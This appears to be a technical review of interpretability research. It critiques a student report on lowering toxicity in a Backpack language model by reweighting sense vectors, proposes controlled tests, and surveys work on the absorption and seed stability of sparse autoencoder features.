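A Backpack has no layers after its sense vectors, so testing whether a single vector is specific to toxicity should be easier than in an ordinary transformer. Agrawal, Dixit and Gupta looked for toxic senses in the 170-million-parameter Backpack and tried to make its text less toxic by reweighting them. Hewitt mentored their 2023 Stanford student report, *Controlling Toxicity using Backpacks*.

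### A toxicity score built from weights

They had the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts up to a total length of 100 tokens. An open hate-speech classifier then scored each text from 0 to 1. For sense ℓ of a word *x*, they computed

$$\mathrm{tox}(x, \ell) = \frac{1}{|S_x|} \sum_{c \in S_x} t_c \, a_c$$

where *S<sub>x</sub>* is the set of prompts that contain *x*, *t<sub>c</sub>* is the classifier's score for prompt *c* and its continuation, and *a<sub>c</sub>* is the average contextualisation weight that the sense receives while the model writes the continuation. A sense therefore scores high if it receives a lot of weight in texts that turn out toxic. Because the classifier reads the prompt too, a hateful prompt raises the score of every sense of its words, even if the model continues it politely.

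Senses 2, 7 and 12 had the highest average scores. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that senses differ in how much they capture a word's potential for toxic text, and that this justifies editing senses instead of whole words. They did not try editing whole words.

The score can differ between senses for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

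$$\mathrm{tox}(x, \ell) = \bar{t}\,\bar{a} + \mathrm{cov}(t, a)$$

The average toxicity $\bar{t}$ is the same for all sixteen senses of a word. The average weight $\bar{a}$ shows only how much the model uses the sense. Only the covariance, which is positive if the sense receives more weight in toxic texts than in others, connects this particular sense with toxicity. Suppose a word occurs in ten prompts, one of which leads to a text with toxicity 1 and nine to texts with toxicity 0 (the numbers are invented):

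| | Weight in the toxic text | Weight in each harmless text | Average toxicity × average weight | Covariance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady sense | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00500 | 0 | 0.00500 |
| Selective sense | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00065 | 0.00135 | 0.00200 |

The steady sense has the higher score, even though it receives the same weight in every text and the selective sense receives four times as much weight in the toxic text as in the harmless ones. Dividing each score by the sense's average weight would correct this. The steady sense would then score 0.10, which is the average toxicity of the texts, and the selective sense would score 0.31.

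Average weights probably differ between sense indices. Each index has a fixed total weight to spread over the text, so one that concentrates on the most recent word has little left for the prompt. Sense 3, which promotes likely next pieces of a phrase, seems to work this way. Senses 7 and 12, whose word lists suggest name associations and general relatedness, may keep some weight on the prompt for much longer because the prompt's subject remains relevant. They would then score high whether or not the text was toxic. To check this, a researcher could set *t<sub>c</sub>* to 1 for every text and recompute the scores. If senses 2, 7 and 12 still scored highest, toxicity would not be the reason.

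The score also doesn't measure which words a sense promotes. A sense with swearwords at the bottom of its list could receive extra weight in heated texts and make the model less likely to swear. It would get a high toxicity score, but turning it down would make the text more toxic.

### The words with the highest scores

To check the score, Agrawal and colleagues rank words by their highest-scoring sense and list the top 25. They find it reassuring that the words often refer to groups targeted by hate speech. The list starts with "homosexuals", "Islam" and "Indian", and also includes "China", "white" and "tourists". "Drunk" and "trash" are the only words that could easily be insults. Most of the others are ordinary words such as "Will", "But", "especially" and "Street".

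A hate-speech classifier detects attacks on groups, so the texts it flags as toxic often name groups, even though the names themselves aren't toxic. Someone who used the score to decide which senses to turn down would start with "homosexuals" and "Islam", and might make the model worse at writing about gay people and Muslims in any context.

The ordinary words may be there partly by chance, because the list includes any word with more than ten occurrences. If 6% of all texts are toxic, about 1 in 40 words that occur in eleven prompts will have at least three toxic texts by chance, which is more than four times the average rate. Words that appear in no prompt get a score of zero, so a rare slur missing from the prompts would rank among the safest words in the vocabulary.

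### Results of the reweighting

Agrawal and colleagues multiplied each contextualisation weight by a factor that depends on the sense's score. In the linear version, the factor is 1 minus λ times the score. In the quantile version, they sorted the senses by score, divided them into five groups and gave each group its own factor, with the smallest for the highest scores. The table shows eight of the 14 settings they tried, listing the factor for the highest-scoring group first. A text counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

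| Setting | Percentile cut-offs | Factors | MAUVE | Average toxicity | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | | | 0.699 | 0.0998 | 6.31% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | | | 0.700 | 0.1010 | 6.19% |
| Linear, λ = 2 | | | 0.705 | 0.1024 | 6.51% |
| Quantile | 99, 80, 40, 20 | 1, 1.1, 1.5, 1.75, 2 | 0.733 | 0.0898 | 5.51% |
| Quantile | 90, 75, 40, 20 | 1, 1.1, 1.5, 1.75, 2 | 0.690 | 0.0999 | 6.00% |
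| Quantile | 90, 75, 40, 20 | 1, 1.1, 1.5, 3, 5 | 0.691 | 0.1011 | 6.30% |
| Quantile | 90, 75, 40, 20 | 1, 1.1, 1.5, 3, 8 | 0.703 | 0.1027 | 6.47% |
| Quantile | 90, 75, 40, 20 | 0.8, 1, 1.5, 3, 5 | 0.070 | 0.1456 | 8.43% |
| Quantile | 99, 80, 40, 20 | 0, 0.1, 1, 1.5, 3 | 0.005 | 0.1051 | 3.31% |

One setting lowered average toxicity by 10% and the toxic share by 13% without lowering MAUVE. Agrawal and colleagues present it as their detoxified model.

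The linear settings probably changed almost nothing. In a ten-word prompt, each word can receive at most a tenth of a sense index's weight on average. Multiplied by an average toxicity of 0.1, this gives a score of about 0.01, so even with λ = 2 the factor would be 0.98. The linear results are still useful as a measure of noise, since they show how much the figures vary when the model stays nearly the same. The toxic share ranged from 6.19% to 6.51% over the three linear settings, so 5.51% is clearly outside that range and 6.00% only slightly.

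All seven quantile settings that scaled any senses down ruined the text, with MAUVE scores between 0.005 and 0.070. The setting in the last row of the table produced the smallest share of toxic texts, but its text no longer resembles human writing. Average toxicity rose in all seven, even where fewer texts reached a toxicity score of 0.5, so the classifier must have given many broken texts a middling score. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports a similar failure in another language model. The paper's strongest edit reduced measured toxicity to zero but raised perplexity by 9,275, and the paper attributes the zero to incoherent output.

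### Sharpening as an alternative explanation

The best setting leaves the top 1% of senses unchanged and scales up all the others. Raising the factors of the bottom two groups from 1.75 and 2 to 3 and 8 hardly changed the results, so the lower groups seem to matter little. Senses with high scores plausibly have most of the influence on the text, since the score rises with weight. If so, the small factors applied to those senses matter most.

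The comparison between the two settings is evidence against the toxicity account. Their factors differ only for senses between the 75th and 80th percentiles of toxicity score, which get 1.5 in the better setting and 1.1 in the other, and for senses between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which get 1.1 and 1 respectively. The better setting therefore gave more influence to senses with high toxicity scores. If these senses were a major source of toxic text, it should have done worse.

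Sharpening could explain the result instead. As Chen and Kim noted about topic steering, scaling up the senses behind a prediction sharpens the distribution, which makes unlikely words even rarer. After a harmless prompt, the unlikely words usually include slurs and swearwords. Scaling senses down flattens the distribution and makes unlikely words more common, which could also be why the text became incoherent. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this explanation, which leads to a different prediction from theirs. If it is correct, scaling up should reduce toxicity mainly after harmless prompts, and could increase it after prompts where an insult is already the most likely continuation.

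A run that multiplied every sense by the same factor, such as 1.1, could have helped decide between the explanations, because this sharpens the distribution without using the toxicity scores. If that run also brought the toxic share down to about 5.5%, the scores would have contributed nothing to the reduction.

### Prompts that became more toxic

For the best setting, Agrawal and colleagues also compare the two models prompt by prompt:

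| | Edited model harmless | Edited model toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model harmless | 17,816 | 818 |
| Unmodified model toxic | 977 | 278 |

After the edit, 977 toxic texts became harmless and 818 harmless texts became toxic, a net improvement of 159 out of 19,889. If a model picks words at random according to their probabilities, running it twice without the edit also changes many texts in both directions, in about equal numbers. Only the difference between 977 and 818 is therefore evidence of an effect, so the edit can't be credited with fixing 78% of the toxic texts.

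McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives a probability of about 1 in 6,000 that chance alone would produce such an imbalance. But Agrawal and colleagues seem to have chosen this setting, the best of 14, using the same prompts, because the counts in the table match the percentages in the comparison of settings. Multiplying the probability by 14 to allow for this gives about 1 in 400. The reduction is therefore probably real, though small, and the test doesn't show what caused it.

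Their examples also raise doubts about what the classifier was measuring. One text that counts as a success for the edit originally scored 0.9972 for toxicity, although it is a rambling passage about neighbours in Portland and Seattle, lessons and eating at Starbucks, and its rudest word is "n00bs". Given a harmless prompt about antibiotics, the unmodified model wrote about doctors and patients, while the edited model used a vulgar word and scored 0.9992. Agrawal and colleagues say this case needs further study, since nothing in the prompt seems likely to cause toxic text.

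### Related tests for gender

Agrawal and colleagues speculate that some senses capture toxicity better than others, and suggest visualising the senses "along toxic dimensions" to check this. Two searches of the preprint literature found no published test of this kind for toxicity. *Differential Backpack Language Models* lists several follow-ups to the original Backpack, on Chinese and other languages, model editing and search, but none on toxicity. The closest work is on gender.

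In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) turned a Backpack into a program that ranks search results. For each sense index, they averaged the cosine similarity between the sense vectors of opposites such as "he" and "she". They took the two indices with the lowest averages to be the most sensitive to gender and halved their weights. A measure of gender imbalance in the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.053, and a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.334 to 0.325. They did at least use the vectors to choose the senses, but they did not halve two other senses for comparison, so the imbalance might have fallen whichever two they chose.

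For each of 20 profession nouns, *Differential Backpack Language Models* chooses the sense whose scores for "he" and "she" differ most. It measures bias as the average absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two pronouns. In an ordinary Backpack with 170 million parameters, removing the chosen sense lowered bias from 1.74 to 1.20. The paper notes that an edit can always reduce bias by damaging the model, so it also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the probabilities of all the other words change. The divergence was 0.052 when the sense was removed. Halving the sense reduced the divergence to 0.015 but lowered bias only to 1.42.

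The gender experiment has no random senses for comparison either. A fair comparison needs random senses that receive about as much weight as the one under test, because most senses receive so little weight in any given text that almost any well-used sense looks important next to a random one. In another part of the paper, removing the ten senses that contributed most to an ordinary Backpack's prediction divided the probability of the target word by about 33, while removing ten random ones changed it by about 1%.

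*Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* compares ways of choosing which sense to boost. The paper adds sense vectors to an existing transformer, boosts one sense of a word by 20%, and checks whether suitable substitutes for the word become more likely. Over 5,161 cases, it reports success in 89.8% when the model's own top predictions guided the choice of sense, 50.6% when the choice was random, and 49.6% when the choice was the sense with the largest contribution. The task is quite different from reducing toxicity, but the result suggests that a score that rises with a sense's weight may be no better than random choice at finding the right sense.

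### A prediction and two word lists

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and "sense 7 is related to toxicity" is too vague. A better claim would be that sense 7 raises the scores of toxic words more than those of similar harmless words, and that removing it reduces toxic text more than removing other senses with the same weight does, without making the model worse at writing about the groups that toxic texts attack. Researchers should write this claim down, with thresholds, before looking at the results. They should also choose the sense using one set of words and prompts and test it on another.

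Three imaginary senses, all with high scores on the measure by Agrawal and colleagues, illustrate how the test could separate different kinds of sense. Sense A promotes insults, sense B promotes the names of groups, and sense C simply keeps a lot of weight on the prompt. The numbers for them below are invented.

The first measurement is vocabulary projection. Hewitt and colleagues' topic score could rank senses by how much they promote a list of toxic words, but it would also reward a sense that promotes all informal language. The list therefore needs controls, matched to the toxic words in frequency and part of speech. With *T* as the toxic words and *M* as the controls, the score for a sense vector *c* is

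$$D(c) = \frac{1}{s_c}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{w \in T} e_w \cdot c \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{w \in M} e_w \cdot c\right)$$

where *s<sub>c</sub>* is the standard deviation of the sense's scores over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by it makes senses of different lengths comparable. The next table gives the average score for each word list, measured in standard deviations from the average word.

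| | Sense A | Sense B | Sense C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 toxic words | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 informal or negative words, such as "dude" and "awful" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 names of groups | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| *D* with informal and negative controls | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| *D* with group names as controls | 1.3 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

Sense C fails the test immediately. Sense B looks fairly specific to toxicity when compared with the first set of controls, and only the comparison with group names shows that it isn't. Researchers might also need separate lists for swearing, threats and attacks on groups. *CausalDetox* (2026), which traces toxicity to attention heads in other models, argues that toxic language may be too varied for a single direction to represent well.

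A histogram like Chen and Kim's would also show how the scores are distributed, which an average can hide. For sense A, most of the toxic words might lie to the right of the centre. For sense B, eleven slurs against groups might lie 3.5 standard deviations to the right while the other 39 toxic words stay near the centre, which would give the same average of 0.9. The histogram would also show whether a sense pushes toxic words down.

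### A probe for each sense index

Word lists miss abuse that uses no listed word. A linear probe can look for it by predicting whether people rated a text as toxic. For each sense index, the input should be everything the index adds to the prediction at the end of the text:

$$o_{\ell} = \sum_{j} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

Researchers can measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from swearwords and group names alone by training a second probe with the labels shuffled among texts that contain the same listed words. They need to test both probes on new texts, shuffling the test labels in the same way for the second probe.

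| Probe accuracy | Sense A | Sense B | Sense C | Average of the other 13 senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 86% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Labels shuffled among texts with the same words | 74% | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Most of sense B's 85% accuracy comes from the listed words, and the remaining 8 points are no more than an average sense provides. The comparison with other senses is important because a Backpack computes all sixteen senses of a word from the same embedding, so all of them may contain some information about whether the word is an insult. Ablation can test whether sense A also produces toxic text.

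### Ablation and harmless mentions

Text quality collapsed when Agrawal and colleagues scaled senses down, changing the weights of a large part of the vocabulary at once, which suggests keeping the ablation small. Removing one sense from a limited set of words is much safer. In the gender experiment of *Differential Backpack Language Models*, such edits changed perplexity on ordinary text by less than 0.004.

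The ablation needs three comparisons. Running the unmodified model a second time shows how much the results vary by chance. Repeatedly removing random senses with similar weights shows the typical effect of a loss of that size. Scaling all senses by a single factor, chosen to sharpen or flatten the predictions as much as the ablation does on average, shows how much of the ablation's effect comes from the change in sharpness alone.

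Researchers should also measure the edited model's loss on texts written by people, separately for harmless texts that mention the groups on the list and for other texts. A model can reduce hate speech by avoiding the subject of Muslims or gay people altogether. The toxicity classifier would record this as an improvement, whereas the loss on an ordinary article about a mosque would go up. In this invented example, the model continues 20,000 prompts:

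| Edit | Toxic share | Increase in loss, harmless texts about groups | Increase in loss, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | | |
| None, second run | 6.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Sense A removed | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sense B removed | 5.0% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sense C removed | 6.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Random senses removed, average of 100 trials | 6.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All senses scaled by one factor | 6.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

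With 20,000 prompts and a toxic share of about 6%, two independent runs will often differ by a quarter of a percentage point, so we can't draw any conclusion from the result for sense C. Removing sense B reduces toxicity by more than Agrawal and colleagues' best setting did, but it makes the model much worse at predicting harmless texts about the same groups, so "talk about groups" would be a more accurate label than "toxicity". Sense A passes this test if removing it also reduces toxicity by more than nearly all of the 100 random trials did.

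The classifier also needs checking on the same harmless texts. If, like Perspective, it gives high scores to harmless sentences about gay people, an edit that stops the model from writing such sentences will appear to reduce toxicity. People who don't know which model wrote each continuation should therefore rate a sample, including some from prompts that express anger without abuse. If removing sense A also made angry complaints milder, the sense would be specific to anger and would promote more than insults.

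## Whether the vectors are stable units of meaning

When we test whether a vector is specific to toxicity, we assume that the vector is a sensible thing to label. This is doubtful for SAE features, because they depend on choices made outside the language model, such as how many features the SAE has, how many can be active at once, and how its weights are randomly initialized. If a feature disappears when one of these choices changes, its label may describe the SAE as much as the language model.

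### Features with holes

Feature splitting is the division of one broad feature into several narrow ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with two features for words that start with L, one active on the lower-case letter and one on the capital. Both are easy to label, so the split does little harm, but anyone who wants to remove the concept has to find both.

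They studied first letters because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and, for each letter, trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the word being spelled (here, "tartan"). They then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder was most similar to the probe.

One SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", although both the model and the probe identified that word's first letter correctly. A second feature was active on "short" in its various spellings. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Removing this second feature had by far the largest effect on the model's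 answer for "short". That effect almost vanished when Chanin and colleagues first took the probe direction out of the feature's vector. On this one word, the feature for "short" supplied the first-letter information in place of the feature for S, which they call feature absorption.

A list of top examples would reveal neither half of this. The first feature's top examples would all start with S and the second's would all contain "short", so both labels would look right. Similarly, a general insult feature might not activate on "idiot" because a separate feature for that word also carried the insult direction. Removing the general feature would then not change how the model processes "idiot", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat the word as an insult.

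### Why sparse training rewards absorption

Let *p* be the model's direction for "starts with S" and *c* its direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. On "sand" the activation vector is *p*, and on "short" it is *p* + *c*. An SAE could learn one feature for each direction. It could also learn *p* and the combined vector (*p* + *c*)/√2, with the *p* feature inactive on "short".

| Word | Separate features: activations | Sparsity cost | With absorption: activations | Sparsity cost |
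|---|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| short | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, and the second is cheaper, so training favours it.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four directions, one present in 25% of the inputs and the others in 5% each. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rare directions occurred only together with the common one, the feature for the common direction did not activate if the rare one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. The data had exactly the structure that SAEs assume, in which each input is a sum of a few active directions. An SAE could therefore fail to recover the model's features even if the superposition hypothesis is entirely correct.

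To measure absorption in real SAEs, they counted the words that met three conditions: the probe identified the letter, all the SAE's main features for that letter were inactive, and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. They regard the rate as an underestimate because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is weakly active.

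Using a less sparse SAE doesn't solve the problem. The letter features of sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words. Less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. These error rates may not apply to toxicity, because "short" always starts with S but "idiot" is not always an insult. An SAE would therefore gain less sparsity by merging the direction for "idiot" with the one for toxicity.

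### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to remove the incentive. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first *m* features each time. Apart from a small auxiliary term, training minimises

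$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. Their main SAEs used five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536.

Suppose the feature for S is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. If the feature for S is active on "short", the smallest reconstruction includes *p* and misses only *c*, so the squared error is 1. If the feature for S is inactive, the smallest reconstruction misses both and the error is 2, so absorption now increases the error.

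Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with several others on Gemma 2 2B. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text, and the Matryoshka SAEs select their active features in the same way. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
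| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train, but they were better than all the other designs at removing one concept without disturbing others. In one test, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions from data in which profession and gender were correlated. Ablating the gender-related features restored more of the classifier's accuracy with a Matryoshka SAE than with the other designs.

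The two designs in the table, however, had about the same explanation scores, even though one had nearly ten times the absorption rate of the other. A good explanation score is evidently weak evidence that a feature fires everywhere it should.

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that such problems come from short-sighted training objectives rather than from fundamental limits of SAEs. Their results support this for absorption. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

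### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an SAE's features depend on its random initial weights. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets those weights. Two SAEs can list the same features in different orders, so Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature of one SAE with exactly one feature of the other and makes the total cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

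By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on a layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

The features that failed to recur were harder to explain on average, but many had convincing labels. For example, one run had a feature for function words in formal and legal language, whose explanation had a detection score of 0.91. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.27 and seemed to respond to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only the first SAE would have had no reason to suspect that another run might lack the feature.

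The overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on activity were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of activations, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose warn that similarities between layers in Gemma Scope may partly reflect a shared starting point, because its developers told them that all its SAEs started from the same seed.

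### Unstable features in a stable space

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that recur across training runs carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text. They tend to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that recurs across runs, so different sets of vectors from different runs may describe the same region of the model.

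A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one run finds the three vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$$

Each set consists of perpendicular vectors of length 1, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between vectors from different sets is 0.67, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two runs share no features. Removing the whole space from the residual stream would have the same effect for either set, but removing a single vector would not. For such features, the space is a better unit to study than any one vector in it.

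The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, but the features were not. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met the same standard was:

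| Training tokens | ReLU SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

These figures may even overstate the overlap. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated random weights. A different seed would probably have lowered the overlap further.

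Two feature vectors can be partly similar and still need different labels. One pair had an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, far higher than two random directions would have. Yet the feature from the small SAE seemed to be about cancer and other medical topics, while the other feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, but only under certain conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different sets of features are equally good, as in the three-dimensional example, no amount of data will determine which set an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking whether a feature recurs before studying it.

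A successful steering experiment shows what a vector does to the model however the researcher found it, so the result holds even if the vector doesn't recur. Failure to recur does cast doubt on claims that the vector is *the* insult feature of the model, that the model has exactly three such features, or that it has none because one SAE didn't contain any.

### Untrained models and simple probes

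A feature could recur in every SAE training run without reflecting anything the language model learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights as well as on trained ones, and found that automated explanation scores did not clearly distinguish the two. Even with random weights, the residual stream depends heavily on the current word because it starts with that word's embedding, so an SAE can find features that respond to single words, which are the easiest kind to explain. An SAE trained on a randomly initialized copy of the model would therefore be a useful control.

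Another test of features is whether they help with practical tasks. Chanin and colleagues found that none of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested had features that could identify first letters as well as a linear probe. In AxBench, probes also detected concepts better than SAE features did. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over simple baselines. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

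In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, and a probe should do best under those conditions. The results are weaker evidence about finding concepts that nobody has thought of in advance, such as the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

### Features as parts of a word's meaning

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, rejects the view that SAE features are the basic parts of meaning. On that view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. One argument for it is that an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding up features, so the features must be the activation's parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose somebody prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be interchangeable,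 and a small stock of them could rebuild many words, but a column is not a part of any word's meaning.

The analogy shows that reconstruction isn't enough, but many features have readable labels, unlike columns of ink, so Grindrod looks at actual features. For "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, an early SAE on a one-layer model had only four noticeably active features. One was for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for words that predict "me" or "myself", and one for verbs related to the body. The first provides most of the explanation of what "growing" means, and it does so in terms of "grow".

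Random samples of features from Gemma 2 2B also look far too specific to be basic, with labels such as air conditioning systems and video compression standards. Matryoshka SAEs only partly solve this problem. In one of them, the group of features meant to be most general included one labelled as error handling in a particular method of compiling code. These labels are machine-written and may be wrong, but they don't suggest that the features form a set of simple meanings.

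Most features in Gemma 2 failed Liu and Deng's test for promoting a coherent group of words, so some features may not have a meaning of this kind. A language model also judged features without access to the test's results, and its agreement with the test averaged 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test therefore does not seem to have rejected many features whose lists of promoted words were obviously coherent.

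Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. On this view, the position of "king" in a model's vector space matters only because it puts the word close to "queen" and "prince". A different space, even one with a different number of dimensions, represents the same meaning if "king" has the same neighbours there. Features would also be points in this network, with their own neighbours.

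A network needs separate points, however, and a vector space is continuous, so there is another direction between any two features. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning systems. That is plausible for unrelated features, but less so for pairs such as river names and overflowing, because Meng and colleagues' model could describe the sum of those two. Seed dependence is another problem. If each run yields different directions, it is unclear which ones belong in the network.

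Holism about word meaning also differs from the claim that a vector's effect depends on the rest of the model. The second claim is hard to deny for an SAE feature, since the same decoder vector would have a different effect if it were added to another model.

### What is different about sense vectors

A Backpack's sense vectors are part of the language model itself and do not come from a second network. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path by which the model computes its output, so that changing them changes the output directly. Sense vectors meet this criterion. A trained model has exactly one set of them, with no reconstruction error and no choice of dictionary size. The same is true of value vectors.

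A Backpack trained from another seed might still distribute what it learns differently among its senses. Testing this would require an experiment like Paulo and Belrose's, but with whole Backpacks instead of SAEs.

Even within a single Backpack, the predictions do not fully determine the sense vectors. Because the weights for each sense index add up to 1, adding the same vector *d* to sense 3 of every vocabulary item changes every output by exactly *d*, and subtracting *d* from sense 10 of every item cancels the change:

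$$\sum_j \alpha_{3ij}\big(C(x_j)_3 + d\big) + \sum_j \alpha_{10ij}\big(C(x_j)_{10} - d\big) = \sum_j \alpha_{3ij}\,C(x_j)_3 + \sum_j \alpha_{10ij}\,C(x_j)_{10}$$

The model would make the same predictions, but the word lists for both senses would change. If *d* strongly promoted "pizza", then "pizza" could appear at the top of the list for sense 3 of "science".

A trained Backpack probably doesn't contain a large shift of this kind. If it did, the lists for a given sense index would start with the same words for every vocabulary item, and the lists that Hewitt and colleagues print do not. But a smaller shift could affect both the lists and the result of an ablation, since setting a sense to zero also removes the shift. The shift has no effect on the difference between two words' vectors at the same index. Researchers could therefore subtract the average of sense 10 over the whole vocabulary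 before reading sense 10 of "nurse". To remove the sense, they could replace it with that average instead of with zero.
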